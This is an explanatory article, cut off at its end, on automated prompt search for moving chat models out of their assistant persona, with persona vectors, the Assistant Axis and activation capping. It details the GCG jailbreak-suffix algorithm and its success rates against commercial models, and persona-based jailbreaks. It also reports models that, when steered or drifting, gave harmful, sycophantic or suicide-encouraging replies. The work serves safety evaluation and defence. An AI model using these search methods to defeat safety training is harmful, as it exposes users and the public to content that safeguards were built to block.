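# Automated prompt search for moving a language model out of its assistant persona

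## Personas, persona directions and prompt search

Automated prompt search for persona shifts is a family of methods for finding inputs that make a chat model adopt a persona other than its default assistant. A persona is the character a model speaks and acts as in a given response. The default assistant persona is the helpful character a model shows after training when no prompt asks for another. Most of the search procedures come from red-teaming, the practice of probing an AI system with adversarial inputs to find its faults before release. Researchers with access to a model's internal state can also use methods from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, to guide the search with a measurement of the model's persona.

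### One model, many characters

During pre-training, developers feed a large language model books, news articles, code and forum threads and adjust its parameters until it predicts well how each document continues. Predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires some model of how the people in it talk, what they want and what they are likely to do next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

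A model at this stage, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped.

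That further training is called post-training. Developers present dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforce helpful and accurate replies, and discourage harmful or inaccurate ones. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one of the characters the model had already learned in pre-training. A base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if its prompt opens with sample conversations in which an assistant helps someone (a set from 2021 had fourteen), which supports this account. A different prompt may therefore be able to select another character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but prompt search only requires that a prompt can still bring out some other characters after post-training.

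Anthropic's research summary *Persona vectors* (2025) describes two public cases of users meeting such characters. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called "Sydney", declared love for users and threatened blackmail. More recently, xAI's Grok briefly identified itself as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Evaluators want to find the inputs that lead to such behaviour before the public does. Saini, Tang and Liu point out in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) that writing candidate prompts by hand takes expertise and scales badly.

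People are also poor at guessing which traits a prompt will bring out. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked users to design a chatbot and estimate its traits, and the users misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that could be analysed. The study compared these estimates with a score computed from the model's internal state, so the result is weaker evidence about how the chatbots would have behaved in conversation.

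A model can change persona without giving a harmful answer. Lambert shows how versions of Llama 3.1 8B with sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic personalities replied to the same question about buying a controlled drug. Every version declined, each in its own voice. A model can also comply with a harmful request in the polite tone of the default assistant. Therefore, neither the refusal rate (the share of responses that decline) nor the harmful-answer rate can be used to measure persona.

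### Activations and persona directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector for each token position, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) explains that one part of each layer, attention, moves information between token positions, while another part, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, so anything added at one layer carries forward to all later ones. Much interpretability work, including Akar's, assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so moving an activation along a concept's direction strengthens that concept.

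A persona direction is a vector that separates responses showing a trait or character from responses that do not. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues published an automatic method for finding these directions, which they call persona vectors. The method needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description.

First, a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that configure a chat model before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts. Next, an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses, rates the answers from 0 to 100, and the procedure drops those that do not match their prompt. Models do not always follow the system prompt, and a kind answer among the "cruel" ones would weaken the contrast between the two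 sets. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues here, keeps a response only if it scores at least 50 for both the trait and coherence.

The last step is arithmetic. For each remaining response, the procedure averages the activations at a chosen layer over all the response's tokens, which gives one vector per response. It then averages these vectors within each group and subtracts:

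$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{\mathbf{r}_1+\dots+\mathbf{r}_m}{m}-\frac{\mathbf{s}_1+\dots+\mathbf{s}_n}{n}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ to $\mathbf{r}_m$ are the vectors of the $m$ responses that show the trait, and $\mathbf{s}_1$ to $\mathbf{s}_n$ are those of the $n$ responses that do not. Because both groups answer the same questions, subject matter and grammar largely cancel, and most of what remains should be the difference in character. Researchers call the result a difference-of-means direction. They repeat the calculation at several layers and keep the vector with the strongest effect on behaviour.

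Karny and colleagues ran the same kind of pipeline on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, without needing to train a model at any step. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts and 40 questions. Pairing each of the ten prompts with every question produced 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and the researchers kept trait-encouraged responses that scored above 50 and trait-discouraged ones that scored below 50.

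Other contrasts fit the same formula. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. Persona directions can also be found in models that haven't been trained as assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from base checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Apertus, two openly released model families, which fits the idea that models learn characters before assistant training.

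### Projection and steering

Two operations make a persona direction useful. Projection measures how far an activation $\mathbf{h}$ lies along the direction:

$$p=\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

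An invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows both. Suppose two sarcastic responses have average activations (5, 6) and (3, 4), and two plain ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The group means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the sarcasm direction is (3, 4), with length 5. A new prompt produces the activation (2, 1), whose projection is (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2.0. The plain mean projects to 1.4 and the sarcastic mean to 6.4, so the new prompt is close to the plain mean. Steering with $\alpha$ = 0.5 moves the activation to (3.5, 3) and raises its projection to 4.5.

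The activation (−2, 4) also has a projection of 2.0, although it lies far from (2, 1). A projection measures movement along only one line, so two prompts with equal scores can leave a model in quite different states.

Researchers use steering to check that a direction affects behaviour. Anthropic reports that adding the "evil" vector to Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led the models to talk about unethical acts, while the sycophancy vector produced flattery and the hallucination vector produced made-up facts. According to Lambert, a model steered towards "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice at a coefficient of 0.5 and extreme content at 2.5, though some research suggests that the effect weakens again if the coefficient grows too large. Steering can also reduce a model's general ability, as happened when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector to undo a bad trait that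 a model had picked up in fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues measured the projection at the last token of the prompt and found that it predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. A search can therefore score a candidate prompt without generating a response or having a judge grade one.

The method does not work for every trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied it to 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10. Across their four groups of traits, Qwen3-8B had a total of 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one that resisted the method, while gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable traits, 29 natural ones and six that resisted.

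One of those six was "evil". The model refused to write answers showing the trait, so there were no positive examples to average. Yet a vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the same model did bring out the trait in the original, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a character. The counts are also rough, because gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers. Zeng and colleagues compared its grading with GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model and found similar trends. Chen and colleagues had previously checked GPT-4.1-mini's grading against human ratings.

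A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides directions that nobody has to specify beforehand. It is a separate network that splits an activation into a small number of active components, called SAE features, drawn from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a readable meaning. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that produced the matching behaviour when researchers injected them into a model's activations.

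### How a prompt search works

A prompt search is an automatic procedure that proposes prompts, scores them and keeps the best for the next round. It usually creates new candidates by altering the current ones. Each candidate's score is a number, such as a projection or a judge's rating. The search selects for whatever the score measures, so it will favor high-scoring prompts even when they lack the property the evaluator cares about.

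White-box search can use the model's weights and activations to calculate a gradient, which estimates how changing the token at each position in the prompt would alter the score. Black-box search uses only the model's outputs, and another language model often proposes the changes. In ProTeGi, one of the methods Saini and colleagues use for comparison, a language model criticises the current prompt and then edits it to address the criticism. Black-box search works on commercial models whose weights are private, but each round gives less information about which change would help.

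The best-known white-box method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced as an attack on safety training. GCG appends a string of tokens, the suffix, to a request that the model would normally refuse, and changes the suffix until the model becomes likely to begin its reply with a fixed string, an affirmative phrase that repeats the request. The loss, which the search tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of that target string given the prompt:

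$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log P(\text{target string}\mid x)$$

The attack rests on the observation that a model which has opened with agreement tends to carry on and comply.

The difficulty lies in the number of possible changes. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token, too many to test at every step. Zou and colleagues cut the number down as follows:

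1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the token choice at each suffix position. This gives every token in the vocabulary an estimated effect at every position.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position. For 20 positions that makes 5,120 possible replacements.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one replacement, at a random position and with a random token from that position's shortlist.
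4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The test in step 4 is necessary because the gradient is only a straight-line estimate of a curved function. For example, the gradient might predict that token A will lower the loss by 0.9 and token B by 0.6, but running the model might show that A raises it by 0.2 and B lowers it by 0.4, so the algorithm chooses B. As the algorithm is written, the best candidate replaces the old suffix even if the old suffix had a lower loss, so a single step can raise the loss. A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates.

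AutoPrompt, an older method, is nearly the same as GCG, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. GCG spreads its candidates over all positions, which made a large difference. In a test that required the model to output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings for Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% for GCG and 3% for AutoPrompt.

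GCG needs white-box access while it searches, but the finished suffix is ordinary text that anyone can send to another model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on the versions of commercial models available at the time. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. They also found that success on the commercial models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off, because the later steps were fitting the suffix to peculiarities of the models used in the search. A persona search can overfit in the same way.

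A fixed output string is a poor target for a change of character because it specifies only the first few words of a reply. Zou and colleagues noted this problem even for their own purpose: if the target were only a first word of agreement, a suffix could succeed by making the model forget the request and tell a joke instead.

Later persona searches use the same loop with a different target. If the score is a projection onto a persona direction, step 1 uses the gradient of that score with respect to the prompt's tokens, called the persona gradient. Saini and colleagues search this way with Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), a relative of GCG that keeps a population of prompts and also rewards fluency, meaning how predictable a prompt is to a language model. Akar instead looks for a suffix that reproduces the activations steering would have caused. A search without access to the model's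 internals has to base its score on what the model writes.

### Whose persona

Red-teaming papers also use the word persona for the attacker. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTeaming*, had GPT-4o rewrite a set of test prompts from the viewpoint of a described person, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user. Their hand-written examples included a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The attack success rate, meaning the share of rewritten prompts that drew a response the judge classed as unsafe, was 0.11 for an existing method without personas, 0.28 with the revisionist and 0.13 with either of the ordinary users. GPT-4o was also the target and the judge in these runs.

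The later version, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), tests six target models. Like the first, it can invent attacker personas during the search. A language model proposes a new persona, a judge rates from 0 to 1 how well it suits the current prompt, and the new persona replaces the old one if it scores at least as high. This is a black-box search with all three parts, but its score does not measure which character the target model answers as, so the target could give all its unsafe responses as the default assistant.

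In persona-shift research, the persona belongs to the target model. What a user reveals about themselves may still affect the model's answers. Deng, Jha and colleagues cite work in which such cues caused refusals and role confusion, even on factual questions. An attacker persona might therefore shift the target's persona as a side effect, and detecting this would require measuring the target's own responses or activations.

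## The Assistant Axis: measuring distance from the default persona

Although a trait's persona direction can score prompts in a search for that trait, a search for any departure from the default assistant persona needs a score that changes no matter which character replaces the default. *The Assistant Axis*, which Christina Lu and four colleagues published in January 2026, provides a candidate, although they did not search for prompts themselves. They recorded the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) playing hundreds of characters, located the default assistant among those characters, and derived a direction that measures how far a response lies from the default assistant.

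### A map of characters

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 human and non-human roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each. They used the same 240 questions for every role, meant to draw answers that depend on the speaker's character. For example, a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should differ when asked how they view people who take credit for others' work.

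Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, which gives 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. To record the default persona, the researchers asked each model the same questions five more times, four times with system prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt.

GPT-4.1-mini then labelled the responses to the role prompts. "Fully role-playing" meant that the model took on the role and did not mention being an AI. "Somewhat role-playing" meant that it still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. The researchers discarded the remaining responses, in which the model refused or ignored the role. They grouped the rest by role and label, so one role could produce two sets, and kept only sets with at least ten responses. For each set, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens to get a "role vector".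 This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the characters. This method finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. It took four components to account for 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, eight for Qwen's and 19 for Llama's. These are small numbers for activations with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues call the space these components span "persona space". On 18,777 ordinary responses from a chat dataset, the components explained only between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations. They think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

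The first component was similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The roles' positions on this component had a correlation above 0.92 between any two of the models. The later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective characters, such as a swarm or a hive, to individual ones, such as a teenager or a procrastinator. In Gemma, it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

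The researchers then measured where the default assistant falls on each of the top ten components, using a scale on which the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1. On the first component, the default assistant was close to one extreme, only 0.03 from the end of the scale. On the other nine it was nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the closer end.

### From the map to an axis

Lu and colleagues used this result to measure resemblance to the assistant directly. At every layer, they subtracted the mean of the fully role-playing vectors from the mean activation of the default responses, and they call the resulting vector the Assistant Axis. The higher a response's projection onto this axis, the more it resembles the default assistant rather than the average role-played character.

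The axis points in a similar direction to the first principal component. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction, because the first component may not separate assistant-like roles from the rest in every model. It did not clearly do so in Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of their three models.

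One end of the axis is an average over a list of roles that the researchers and Claude chose, so the axis could depend on that list. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) partly checked this in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt the English axis for Qwen from a random sample of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis. Two independent runs of this reduced procedure had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so the smaller sample made almost no difference. When they instead contrasted the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis, using the persona-vector method of Chen and colleagues, the similarity fell to 0.831. The direction is therefore stable under random sampling from the original list but changes with the choice of contrast. Neither test used an independently chosen list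 of roles.

Lu and colleagues also asked whether post-training creates the axis. They took it from post-trained models and used it to steer base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more supportive and professional speakers, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The assistant end thus seems to draw on helpful human characters from pre-training, while associations such as being an AI seem to be added later.

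### Steering along the axis

The researchers ran two steering tests to check that the axis affects behaviour. The first measured how readily a model gives up its identity as an assistant. They selected 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. An unsteered model would typically adopt such a role while still describing itself as an AI. They combined four system prompts per role with five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", to make 1,000 test prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged whose perspective each response took.

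Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made all three models more likely to take on another identity, but the kind of identity differed by model. Qwen most often took on a human identity. When asked its name while playing a debugger, it answered "Qwen" without steering, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Gemma preferred nonhuman characters, and Llama, which left the assistant persona most often, divided evenly between human and nonhuman ones. Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into mystical, theatrical prose, so a search that rewarded the lowest possible projection onto the axis might produce that prose even if the evaluator wanted a coherent character.

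The second test used persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of system prompt and question, covering 44 categories of harm, from a dataset by Shah and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 again judged the responses, and agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 responses. The three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the jailbreak, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when they received the question alone.

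Steering towards the assistant end lowered the harmful-answer rate significantly, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was told to play an eco-extremist, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Tracking only refusals would have missed most of this effect. Steering in the opposite direction raised the harmful-answer rate slightly, though text quality declined at high strengths.

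Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen with a jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot. They combined it with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave harmful answers 51.1% of the time without steering, 22.9% with strong steering towards the assistant and 57.7% with steering away from it. This is a replication by a separate team with different requests and a different judge, but on a model the original study had already tested.

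### Activation capping

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, even one that is already typical of the assistant. Lu and colleagues wanted an intervention that acts only when the model moves too far away, and devised activation capping. It sets a minimum, $\tau$, for the projection onto the axis:

$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\tau,\;0)$$

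Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{v}$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. If the projection of $\mathbf{h}$ onto $\mathbf{v}$ is below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $\mathbf{v}$ to raise it to $\tau$. Otherwise the minimum is zero and $\mathbf{h}$ doesn't change.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the axis is $\mathbf{v}$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $\tau$ = 3.5. The activation (1, 2) has a projection of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, which is 1.5 below $\tau$. Capping adds 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, 0.9) and produces (2.2, 2.9), whose projection is 3.5. The activation (4, 3) has a projection of 5.0, so capping leaves it unchanged. In both cases, the component perpendicular to the axis stays the same. Capping therefore limits the distance from the default but does not directly remove other differences between characters.

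To choose $\tau$, the researchers took the projections of 912,000 responses from their earlier runs and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and is also roughly where the average default response lies. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

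With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so a model that gave harmful answers to 80 of 100 jailbreaks would still do so for about 32. Lu and colleagues selected these settings from a sweep over layers and thresholds because they did well on such tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller for new jailbreaks.

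### Drift during conversation

A model can also leave the default persona without any instruction to play a role. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, and studied it in simulated conversations on coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They invented five users for each subject, and another model wrote 20 topics for each user, which made 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user in separate runs. The model under study had no system prompt.

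In coding conversations, the average projection stayed within the assistant's normal range. Writing conversations were mostly stable too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then tested how well the latest user message predicts the reply's projection onto the Assistant Axis. They converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and used regression to predict the projection from them. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance (R²) in the reply's projection, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

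These two results are compatible. Suppose that a request for debugging help brings the projection to 8 whatever came before. The change is +5 after an emotional exchange at 3, and zero after another coding turn at 8. The message is enough to predict the position in both cases, but predicting the change also requires the starting point. The results suggest that a model's position depends more on the current request than on drift accumulated over earlier turns. A slow build-up is still possible, because users write each message in response to the conversation so far, so the message reflects some of that history.

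Lu and colleagues grouped the messages by type to compare their effects. Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing and how-to requests kept the model near its default persona. Demands that the model reflect on its own nature or describe its experience moved it away, as did emotional disclosures and requests for a specific authorial voice.

In one case study, ordinary requests moved Qwen back toward the assistant persona. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection dropped as the model began to supply unethical information. It dropped further when the user asked about the character's background, which required an invented life story. It rose when the user asked for explanations and how-to advice, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these questions, the projection was back in the assistant's range,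 and Qwen, which had consistently complied until then, refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This is a single conversation with one model, but it fits the regression. A prompt that scores well on the turn it was optimised for may lose its effect after a few ordinary questions.

In other case studies the user kept pressing the model and the projection stayed low. Qwen came to endorse a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, and Llama encouraged a distressed user who hinted at suicide. When the researchers replayed these conversations with the same user messages but with capping, the models gave more measured replies and pointed the users towards other people. A real user might have written something different after the first changed reply, so the replays show the effect on individual responses better than the effect on a whole conversation.

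### Where projection and persona come apart

The drift study assumes that a lower projection means a less assistant-like model. Independent work supports this in some settings but not in others. *Many Are My Names* (2026) provides supporting evidence. It reports that strengthening or weakening a set of SAE features shifts a model between assistant and role-play, both in the generated text and along an axis built much like that of Lu and colleagues. However, the paper treats its axis only as a measuring scale, "not as a canonical or unique Assistant-persona direction".

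*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long agentic coding sessions, provides a counterexample. Its experiment on Qwen 3 32B measured the gap in projection onto the published Assistant Axis between a model that had drifted during a session and a fresh one. It then steered the drifted model along the axis by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times that gap. The projection recovered smoothly as the steering increased, but an LLM judge's score for the model's behaviour did not recover with it.

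The experiment steered at only one layer. Lu and colleagues had found that capping needs several layers to be useful, so steering at more layers might have worked better. Even so, the experiment shows that an intervention can restore the projection without restoring the behaviour. Prompt search risks the reverse error, since a prompt could lower the projection while the model behaves much as before. The experiment also limits how far we can generalise the finding that coding conversations are stable, which came from simulated chats of at most 15 turns.

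Language is another source of false readings. Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen in each of 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743 across the 30 non-English languages. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the low value for Swahili, because the axes from two independent Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Similarity to the English axis was generally higher for languages with a larger share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web text. Gemma and Llama showed the same trend.

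The model's default responses also shifted with language. When Yoo and colleagues projected them onto the English axis, only the English responses lay above Lu and colleagues' capping threshold. The other 30 languages fell below it, and those with the least web text generally fell furthest. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter a model's normal behaviour in every other language. For the same reason, a search that used the English axis could improve its score just by getting the model to reply in Swahili. The search would need to score each reply against a baseline in the same language, preferably on that language's own axis.

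Yoo and colleagues translated their prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol and had no native speakers check them, so translation quality may account for part of the differences. The differences also had a modest effect on steering away from the assistant, where a language's own axis produced a harmful-answer rate 2.1 percentage points higher than the English axis did.

### Distance and harm

Even where the projection measures distance reliably, an evaluator needs to know whether that distance predicts harm. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn conversations. For the first turn, they combined each of the 275 role prompts with ten questions unrelated to the role, which made 2,750 openings. They paired every opening with each of 440 harmful questions as the second turn. They compared the projection in the first turn with the rate of harmful answers in the second.

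The further a model was from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 in strength. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings (the square of the correlation). Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it had mixed results.

A low projection on the Assistant Axis is evidence that the model has left its default persona, but it does not show which character has replaced it or whether that character is harmful. For example, the angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

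A projection measures position along one line, so the angel and the demon can still differ along the other dimensions of persona space. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on persona vectors and what counts as an individual in a language model, argues that one dimension cannot capture the meaningful variation across personas. Lu and colleagues add that some of what makes up the assistant may not be linear, and that the model's weights may encode other parts that never appear explicitly in its activations.

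The axis is therefore a reasonable score for a search for any departure from the default, provided that someone then reads the responses or measures them in another way. A search for a particular kind of character needs a direction specific to that kind. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) adapts Lu and colleagues' role prompts for this purpose. Its deception axis uses eight deceptive personas (including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator), seven honest ones (including a fact-checker and a whistleblower), and a default assistant as an anchor. On such an axis, two characters equally far from the default can score differently if one is more deceptive.

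*Where is the Mind?* notes in its review of earlier work that persona vectors for different traits are not at right angles to each other and tend to shift together when developers fine-tune a model. A prompt that raises the projection on one of these more specific directions may therefore raise it on several others, and a search that scores only the first would not detect the other increases.

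## RESGA and SAEGA: searching with the gradient of a persona direction

In January 2026, Saini and colleagues published two methods that use a persona direction to search for prompts. RESGA (residual gradient ascent) and SAEGA (sparse autoencoder gradient ascent) both look for a short string of tokens that, when placed before a question, moves the model's activations away from an unwanted trait. They use the same search and differ only in how they construct the direction. The researchers tested both methods on sycophancy, hallucination and "myopic reward" (a preference for short-term rewards over better long-term outcomes), using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

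In the paper, Saini and colleagues search only for prompts that move the model away from a trait. Reversing the sign of the direction would make the same procedure search for prompts that move it towards the trait, but they did not test this. They warn in their impact statement that someone could adapt the method to find jailbreaks automatically. They also did not test a search for any departure from the default persona, which would not need the reversal because it would move the model away from the Assistant Axis.

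### Two ways to build the direction

RESGA uses a difference-of-means direction, calculated from labelled examples with and without the trait. This direction is dense, meaning it includes every average difference between the two groups, whether or not it is related to the trait.

SAEGA builds its direction from a few SAE features instead. The autoencoder calculates how active feature $i$ is for an input $\mathbf{x}$ as follows:

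$$a_i(\mathbf{x})=\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})+b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})$ is the language model's activation, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's own direction and $b_i$ is an offset. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, which leaves most features inactive. SAEGA selects $K$ features and adds up their directions, weighting each by the difference between its mean activation on examples with the trait, $\bar{a}_i^+$, and on examples without it, $\bar{a}_i^-$:

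$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{SAE}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\bar{a}_i^+-\bar{a}_i^-)\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

In an invented example, one feature has direction (1, 0) and a mean activation of 3 on sycophantic examples and 1 on the others. A second has direction (0.6, 0.8) and means of 1 and 3. Weighting each direction by its difference in means gives the combined direction 2 × (1, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −1.6). Moving an activation away from this direction weakens the first feature and strengthens the second.

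Saini and colleagues used 20 features, compared with about 50 that are normally active for each token. The paper gives two accounts of how they chose them. According to the method section, they held each feature at a fixed value, measured how the model's behaviour changed, and kept the features with the largest effects. The implementation notes instead describe ranking features by how much their activation differs between the two groups of examples. Only the intervention in the method section tests whether a feature makes the model's answers more sycophantic, because a feature can be active in sycophantic text without having that effect.

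### The objective

The search scores a prompt $\mathbf{t}$ by its scaled projection onto the direction:

$$s(\mathbf{t})=\frac{\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{t})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{t})\rVert}$$

This projection divides by the length of the activation, whereas an ordinary projection divides by the length of the direction. Because $\mathbf{v}$ is fixed throughout a search, the score depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction, so a prompt cannot improve its score just by producing a longer activation.

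A search on this score alone tends to produce gibberish, since most strings of tokens are not language and nothing in the score favours those that are. The full objective therefore subtracts a penalty for improbable text, and the search tries to make the result as large as possible:

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t})=-s(\mathbf{t})-\lambda\,\bar{H}(\mathbf{t})$$

$$\bar{H}(\mathbf{t})=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

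$\bar{H}$ is the mean cross-entropy of the prompt's $n$ tokens. It is about 3 if a language model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, and about 7 if the probability is 1 in 1,100. The fluency weight $\lambda$ sets how much $\bar{H}$ counts against the prompt.

Suppose prompt A has a scaled projection of 0.6 and a mean cross-entropy of 3, while prompt B has 0.2 and 7. B is further from the trait but much less fluent. The better choice depends on the weight:

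| Fluency weight | Prompt A | Prompt B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.6 − 0.15 = −0.75 | −0.2 − 0.35 = −0.55 | B |
| 0.1 | −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9 | −0.2 − 0.7 = −0.9 | tie |
| 0.2 | −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2 | −0.2 − 1.4 = −1.6 | A |

In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) measured the cross-entropy of 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large collection of text, and found a mean of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean, as within the range of ordinary text. Prompt A would fall inside this range and prompt B outside it.

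The effect of a given weight also depends on the length of the direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, the scaled projections of two prompts can differ by at most 2. At a weight of 1, prompt B's extra cross-entropy would lower its score by 4 points, more than any difference in projection could offset. If $\mathbf{v}$ were ten times as long, a difference in projection could offset that loss. The same weight can therefore produce ordinary text for one trait and gibberish for another, and Thompson and colleagues note that targets on different scales need different settings.

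The objective does not make the search stop when the model becomes neutral. A prompt whose activation is at right angles to the sycophancy direction has a scaled projection of zero, but the score keeps improving as the activation turns towards the opposite direction. If the opposite of sycophancy were contrariness, a fully successful search would produce a model that disagrees with its users.

### The EPO loop

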